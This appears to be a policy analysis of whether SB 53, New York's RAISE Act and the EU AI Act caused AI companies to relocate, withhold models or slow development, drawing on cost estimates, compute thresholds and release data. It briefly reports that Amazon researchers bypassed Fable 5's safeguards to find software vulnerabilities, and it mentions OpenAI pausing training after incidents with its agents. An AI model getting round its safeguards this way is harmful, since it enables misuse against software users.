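When critics say that a law will make AI companies "leave", they may mean that a company will move its headquarters, stop serving customers in a market, or delay or withhold a particular product. They often don't distinguish between these. For example, National Law Review reported warnings about companies leaving New York and about products being withheld there in a single sentence. But withdrawing a model would free a company from most of its duties under these laws, while moving its headquarters would not.

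The EU's rules and New York's final act both reach models offered in their territory, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. A San Francisco developer that moved its whole staff to Austin but kept its customers would therefore keep almost all of its duties. (It might escape parts of SB 53's whistleblower section, if California's labour law doesn't protect people who work in Texas.)

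Trade groups shared Perault and Ramaswamy's complaint about the RAISE Act's reach. In the coalition letter that R Street Institute published, they objected that the bill would regulate developers "irrespective of their physical location" and make New York a de facto national regulator. Chamber of Progress signed that letter, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the bill was "an eviction notice", because moving out of New York would not free a developer from a law that applies regardless of location.

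The complaint weakens the forecast that companies would relocate, but not the forecast that they would withdraw their products. Withdrawal may not make business sense, however, because a developer would lose its New York sales. New York has about 6% of the US population, so a developer that earns $500 million a year, half of it in the United States, might have $15 million in sales there. It would give up those sales to avoid a registration, a tighter reporting deadline and a fee of perhaps $1 million. On the same assumptions, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would lose around $600 million in sales.

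Withdrawing could still make sense for a company that expects large fines or long delays, or that earns almost nothing in the state. Open-source developers often earn that little, but they would struggle to withdraw.

### Threats and outcomes

The best-known warnings about California came during the debate over SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. In a letter of 7 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Senator Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". The point about incorporation is weak, because Delaware law already governs OpenAI's corporate boards even though the company has its headquarters in San Francisco.

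Two weeks later Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, repeated Lofgren's warning and added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Kwon did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. However, an unnamed person familiar with the company's property plans said OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024). The trade group Chamber of Progress predicted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would flee and take their tax revenue with them.

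Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). That answers the claim about headquarters, but not Lofgren's claim about unreleased models. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London on 24 May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. He objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have covered large models such as GPT-4. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. On 26 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to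 DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

OpenAI stayed and later signed the Code. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own set of duties instead of treating them all as high-risk, so the condition Altman had attached to his threat was never met. OpenAI's decision to stay therefore doesn't quite prove that the threat was empty.

The case most easily mistaken for a response to SB 53 dates from September 2025, the month Newsom signed the law. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option. According to SFist's (2025) summary of the report, they were worried that the state's attorney general would block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and that this could cost it about $19 billion in funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according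 to the Wall Street Journal* gives the same reason, and neither account mentions SB 53. OpenAI said it had "no plans to leave", in a statement quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

Moving might not have helped OpenAI there either, because the attorney general also supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

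| Date | Who | Threat or warning | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2023** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Stop operating in the EU | Draft AI Act's high-risk category | Retracted after two days; OpenAI stayed |
| **July 2024** | Elon Musk | Move SpaceX and X to Texas | California law on schools and gender identity | SpaceX moved its headquarters |
| **August 2024** | Zoe Lofgren | Companies incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California | SB 1047 | Untested: Newsom vetoed the bill |
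| **August 2024** | Jason Kwon, OpenAI | Engineers and entrepreneurs leave California | SB 1047 | Untested: Newsom vetoed the bill |
| **During the SB 1047 debate** | Chamber of Progress | Technology companies flee California | SB 1047 | Untested: Newsom vetoed the bill |
| **June 2025** | Chamber of Progress | "Eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups | June text of the RAISE Act | Untested: legislators replaced the text |
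| **September 2025** | Unnamed OpenAI executives | Move out of California | Review of OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters there |

Musk is the only person in the table who carried out a move, and the reason had nothing to do with AI.

### Who has moved, and who has stayed

Among frontier developers, xAI, Musk's AI company, has had the clearest change of address since 2025. Musk merged it with SpaceX in February 2026, arguing that "Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). Digital Watch's *SpaceX headquarters officially moves to Texas city of Starbase* reports that SpaceX now has its headquarters at its Texas launch site, so xAI has a Texan parent company.

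Musk announced SpaceX's own move in July 2024, before legislators had written SB 53. According to InnovationMap, the "final straw" was a California law that stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's change of gender identification.

The merger did not reduce xAI's duties in California. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so joining a company as large as SpaceX puts xAI firmly among the large frontier developers. Engineers also don't necessarily move when their company gets a new parent. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021 amid frustration with pandemic lockdowns, but Fortune (2024) found that it still had an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto three years later.

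Taxes make recent departures from California harder to interpret. Proposition 40, a measure on the November 2026 ballot, would have charged a one-time tax of 5% of net worth to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. A founder who moved away in the last weeks of 2025 could therefore have been avoiding either the tax or the AI law, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

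The tax would probably have been a stronger motive to leave California than SB 53. A founder worth $20 billion would have owed $1 billion, about 1,600 times the $625,000 a year that SB 53 is roughly estimated to add to the costs of a developer with an existing safety programme. But the tax would have fallen personally on the founder, who could have moved to another state and left the company, its staff and its legal duties in San Francisco.

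Newsom, who had signed SB 53, opposed the tax and warned that it would drive away the state's richest residents. Voters rejected it by 52.9% to 47.1%, according to the count in Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to the campaign against it. Voters also passed Proposition 42, which may block future taxes on income and assets, according to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Macias (2026), in *California faces one-two punch as voters reject wealth tax*, reported that critics still predicted departures over the state's tax climate. Anyone counting departures in 2027 will have to ask each company why it left, and some companies may prefer to cite regulation even if their founders' taxes were the reason.

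The best evidence that a leading developer chose to stay is a memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025, four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In it, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California and said it would hire more people and expand its offices there. It attributed much of its growth to being in California and having access to the state's talent. SFist had already reported that the company was investing millions in new San Francisco offices, a year after the reported pause in its expansion talks.

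OpenAI had a strong reason to make this promise, because the attorney general agreed in return not to object to the restructuring. The promise is also subject to the boards' legal duties, and the company can move its headquarters after giving 21 days' notice. Even so, SB 53 was already law, and a company that expected the law to make California unworkable would probably have resisted promising to expand there. Lease and staff figures for all the main developers, before and after January 2026, would be a much better measure than one company's memorandum.

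New York has no comparable test yet, because its act does not apply until January 2027. The coalition letter includes a baseline figure from the trade group Tech:NYC of more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the state, including 35 valued at over $1 billion. A later count could show whether that number fell, but a fall would be weak evidence of the act's effect, because start-ups close and move for many reasons and nearly all of them are too small for the act's heavier duties.

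New York's public list of registered companies should make withdrawals by the largest developers easier to see. If a well-known large developer is missing from the list in 2027, it has either stopped offering its frontier models in the state or broken the law.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies have a longer record of withholding products from Europe than from either state, although they did not usually blame the AI Act. Lofgren's letter cited one of these cases as evidence against SB 1047. Meta had just decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe, and Lofgren attributed the decision to Europe's "precautionary rules".

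That description covers several laws. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment while it was in dispute with Europe's privacy regulators over training on users' posts. In other cases, the company or the regulator named a specific law.

| Product | What happened | Law blamed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard chatbot** | Google postponed its EU launch in June 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator | Data protection | Launched in July 2023 |
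| **Meta's AI assistant** | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 after a request from the same regulator | Data protection | Launched in March 2025 |
| **Apple Intelligence** | Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold the features back from EU iPhones | Competition: the Digital Markets Act | Launched in spring 2025 |
| **Meta's multimodal Llama models** | Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release them in the EU | Regulation in general, during a dispute over data protection | Meta's licence for its 2025 multimodal models still excluded EU-based developers |

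These cases support the claim that European regulation can keep AI products from Europeans for months or longer. They are weak evidence about the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, because those duties began only in August 2025. A company could have withheld a model in anticipation of them, and Meta's complaint was vague enough to include them. But the privacy regulator would have raised the same questions about Bard and Meta's assistant without the AI Act.

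Companies also have some freedom in choosing which reason to give for a delay. A developer might launch late in Europe because it lacks computing capacity or because the product is not ready in enough languages, but blame a regulator because that is less embarrassing and puts pressure on legislators who are still negotiating. The reasons in the table may still be true, and Ireland's regulator did intervene in two of the cases.

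Delaying a launch is a more plausible response to the AI Act than leaving the EU. A developer that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose 20% of its turnover every year by leaving, to avoid fines of at most 3%. Launching one model there three months late would lose it only three months of that model's EU sales and give it time to finish its paperwork. A fair test of the Act's effect would therefore compare release dates inside and outside the EU for models launched since August 2025, excluding delays that companies attribute to privacy or competition law.

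Anthropic, which signed the Code, made Fable 5, one of the most capable models of 2026, available worldwide, including in Europe, where the duties were in force. Europeans lost access to the model for almost three weeks in June on the US government's orders.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

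Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including customers in California and France.

The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. But it trained an additional filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

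Nationality did affect access to Mythos 5. The government approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for international partners at the end of the month. A European company in that programme would therefore have waited longer than an American one, for reasons unrelated to the AI Act.

Anthropic's newest model was unavailable in Europe on 20 June 2026 because of a US government order, so someone counting missing products could wrongly attribute its absence to European regulation. The administration that issued the order had spent the previous year trying to clear away state AI laws and, as CSIS observes, was still broadly deregulatory. The order also went further than the Commission had. The US government had already forced a model off the market when a Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could recall one in extreme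 cases.

The US government restricted Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

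## Have the laws slowed AI development or hurt start-ups?

Companies that stayed in California and kept selling in Europe may still have built less, or built it later, because of the laws. Costs that a large developer would hardly notice may also have hurt start-ups. How likely these effects are depends first on how many companies the laws cover.

### How many companies do the laws cover?

There are probably around ten large frontier developers. Neither California nor New York seems to have published a list, though New York's public register should provide one in 2027. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (through its parent, SpaceX) all easily pass the $500 million revenue test, and some Chinese companies would too. Outsiders mostly have to guess which of them have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, because developers keep these figures from their competitors.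 When the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for very large models in 2024, it expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation from public information, identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from earlier trends, it projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, equivalent to three each from ten developers.

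Counts for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP are also estimates. To find candidates from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three early models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This method can miss a model that used a lot of computation but scored badly. It also becomes less useful as developers learn to reach the same score with less computation. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and a complete list would be much better than any outside estimate.

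Estimating the cost of a training run at each threshold helps show which companies could reach it. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million.

| Training computation | Rough price of the run | What it triggers | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^23 FLOP** | $140,000 | EU's lighter duties | More than 30 companies, judging by the AI Office's information requests |
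| **10^25 FLOP** | $14 million | EU's heavier duties | No reliable count |
| **10^26 FLOP** | $140 million | State laws' lighter duties | About 30 models by January 2027, as projected |
| **10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue** | $140 million | State laws' heavier duties | Perhaps ten companies |

These prices exclude staff, data and failed experiments, and they will fall as chips improve. If the price of computation halves every two years, a 10^26 run will cost $14 million in less than seven years. So the American Innovators Network's prediction that every start-up would eventually be covered could come partly true for the lighter duties, which have no revenue test.

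### Most Claude models fall below the states' threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Claude needs. Epoch AI's projection of 30 models may therefore be too high.

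Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, because a company needs only one model above 10^26 FLOP to qualify. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more than that. But SB 53's framework and transparency reports have to cover only the models above the threshold. A company that released eight models in a year, two of them above 10^26 FLOP, would have to publish only two transparency reports.

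SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, which could push some models over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figures already include this later training. The result can still depend on where a company starts counting. For example, a company might train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and use another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Six months later, it trains the same model with a further 2 × 10^25 and releases the result under a new name. The new model is a frontier model if the company counts from the original run, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but is far below the threshold if it counts only the latest training. The statute's wording favours counting from the original run, so a company that keeps improving one model will cross the threshold sooner than one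 that starts afresh.

The state laws probably reach fewer models than many forecasters assumed, which reduces both their cost and their benefit. McCandlish said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and blamed it for leaving the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because the attack would have fallen outside most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident whatever the model's size.

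Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a draft federal bill with the lower threshold. He said Anthropic had written it and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Whether the start-up would then face heavy compliance costs depends mostly on whether the bill also has a revenue test.

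### How could costs reach a start-up?

Start-ups are most likely to have duties of their own in the EU, where a training run costing about $140,000 can make a company a provider of a general-purpose model. Neither state law applies to a developer that small. In California, a start-up like Safe Superintelligence, which might pass 10^26 FLOP before it earns any revenue, would have only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty.

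These rules are unlikely to burden start-ups that adapt other companies' models. A start-up adapting a 10^25 FLOP model would need to spend about $4.6 million on computation to exceed the EU's one-third threshold for modifications. The state laws appear to count only the computation that a developer uses itself, so fine-tuning a huge open model wouldn't make a start-up a frontier developer.

Large developers could pass some of their duties on to customers through contracts, for example by requiring them to keep logs or report suspicious use. The state laws do not require such terms. Nobody seems to have compared developers' terms of service before and after January 2026, though doing so would be fairly easy. Developers could also raise their prices, but SB 53 gives them little reason to. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue passed on all of its estimated $625,000 in compliance costs,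 a start-up that spends $1 million a year on its models would pay $31 more.

An effect on investors is harder to rule out, since they might avoid a company that could one day face the heavier state duties. But even a company that reached $500 million in revenue without any safety programme might pay only around $3.75 million a year to comply. An investor who gives a start-up a 5% chance of growing that large should expect an annual cost of less than $200,000, and only years from now. Fear of stricter future laws could matter more. A reasonable test would compare AI investment in California with AI investment elsewhere, excluding the few enormous deals that dominate the totals.

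### PerceptIn's compliance costs

PerceptIn, a start-up that made self-driving vehicles, has been cited as an example of what state AI laws do to small companies. James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, wrote in Fortune on 30 January 2026 that PerceptIn had budgeted $10,000 to comply with America's AI regulations, spent more than $344,000 per project, and gone out of business two months earlier. They wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but their article mentions neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act.

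The figures come from PerceptIn's own executives, and they are not about American AI laws. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, described three projects, all of them abroad:

- In China, which had no relevant rules yet, PerceptIn had to devise its own tests and spent $25,000 a month on a test site, or $300,000 a year.
- A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but the work took 400 days and cost $200,000.
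- In Japan, PerceptIn spent $500,000 over two years on preparation and marketing to win the government's confidence.

These three costs average $333,000, close to the company average of $344,000 per project that Wu and Liu gave. American rules therefore probably contributed little to the figure, and any that did would have been vehicle rules. An earlier PerceptIn paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), found that a technically ready vehicle took at least eight months to enter commercial service.

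SB 53 cannot have caused any of this. Wu and Liu published their figures more than two years before Newsom signed it, and PerceptIn closed about a month before the law took effect. The law covers general-purpose models that cost roughly $140 million to train, while PerceptIn's average research budget for a project was $150,000. Richardson and Tanenblatt also gave no evidence that compliance costs closed the company.

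They attributed another figure to "Harvard Kennedy School researchers", who they said had found that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a start-up's 13% profit margin into a 7% loss. The source appears to be *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article by Wu and Liu in Kennedy School Review, a student publication. The article describes "our first-hand experience" with PerceptIn, but the figure comes from a simulation of an imaginary company with $2 million in revenue, whose fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. Any new expense of $400,000 would have the same effect. The "tech giant" used for comparison has revenue of only $20 million. The simulation fairly illustrates why fixed costs hurt small companies more, but it doesn't show how large compliance costs are.

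PerceptIn's experience in Europe still shows how a company can underestimate compliance costs. Its costs there were 20 times what it expected because the city had no standard process and each technical answer led to more questions. A small company answering the AI Office's first information requests could easily budget too little for the same reasons.

### Has development slowed?

AI development has not visibly slowed since January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model when it came out in November 2025, scored about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. That gain of about 20 points in a year is larger than the earlier trend, in which the best score had been rising by about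 14 points a year since September 2024.

The main acceleration began before any of these laws applied. Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, when the best score started to rise almost twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 around the time Anthropic's progress sped up. That timing is poor evidence that the law helped, and a slowdown then would have been equally poor evidence that it hurt.

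Investment has also kept growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown fourfold each year, and OpenAI's has grown threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, but it slowed well before the laws.

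Release dates also show little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 five months later, and no leading developer seems to have said publicly that a state frontier law delayed a model.

This is good evidence against a large slowdown, but it does not rule out smaller harms. To measure the laws' effect, researchers would need to compare covered developers with similar ones that the laws do not cover, and there are hardly any. SB 53 covers the leading American developers, and most of them also have duties in the EU. Chinese developers are a poor comparison because American export controls limit their access to chips. Demand for AI also rose quickly over the same months, so developers would probably have grown with or without the laws.

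Fast growth can hide large costs. If SB 53 had delayed every step of Anthropic's expansion by two weeks, the company's spending, at a growth rate of fourfold a year, would be about 5% lower at any given time. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would be $2 billion a year, thousands of times the estimated cost of the paperwork. Nobody could detect such a reduction without knowing to within a few percent what Anthropic would otherwise have spent.

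Epoch AI's capabilities index is also too imprecise to show a delay of one month. Its margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of almost seven points, which is about half a year of progress at 14 points a year.

A slowdown in 2027 would be just as hard to interpret, because developers are also slowing down for other reasons. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* in September that OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July amid a series of incidents with its agents. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on how far they advance their models until they can monitor them better. Kaplan responded by publishing data that could help set such limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's own voluntary steps. If progress slows after New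 York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January, critics may blame the laws for a delay that the companies chose.

### Better tests

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing the dates when the same model reaches different markets, which holds the model's quality and the general demand for AI constant.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organisation GovAI, compared the availability of 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of these 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mainly data protection law, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing capacity. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked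 any release.

The UK is a useful second comparison because its data protection law resembles the EU's but the AI Act does not apply there. If the Act were delaying models, delays should have grown in the EU relative to the UK after the Act's duties began in August 2025. But in the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. The data end before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so the same comparison for 2027 will be a stronger test. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take account of the risk that regulation delays access to the latest models.

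This design misses delays that affect every market equally. If a company holds back a model everywhere for three weeks while it finishes the report that the EU's Code requires, the EU and US launch dates still match and the study records no delay. The method also can't measure delays caused by SB 53, because developers normally release a model in California and the rest of the country at the same time.

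Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below a threshold. If SB 53's heavier duties were expensive, some companies might hold their revenue just under $500 million or stop training just short of 10^26 FLOP. No study seems to have tried this for the frontier laws, and with perhaps ten companies above the line, there would be too little data. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's models fall below the compute threshold, but this may not be evidence of avoidance. Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which reduce the computation a model needs.

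### Companies that never existed

Critics can reply that all of these tests miss the most important losses, because records of launch dates, benchmark scores and investment cover only what somebody went on to build. They don't include the company a researcher would have founded had she not read the EU's documentation rules and taken a job at Google instead, or the model a developer abandoned before announcing it.

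This is a sound objection to treating a growing industry as proof that the laws are harmless. The survey of German app developers suggests that such losses do occur under data protection law. But the objection does not show how large the losses are.

If the EU's duties deter enough small developers, European models should have become unusually common just below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and rare just above it, since August 2025. The threshold is low enough for many developers to be near it, and outsiders can often estimate an open model's training computation by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters comes to 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP if trained on 2 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and about 1.06 × 10^23 if trained on 2.2 trillion, just above it. Counting models would still miss founders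 who gave up before training anything, and researchers could find them only by asking people about companies they decided not to start.
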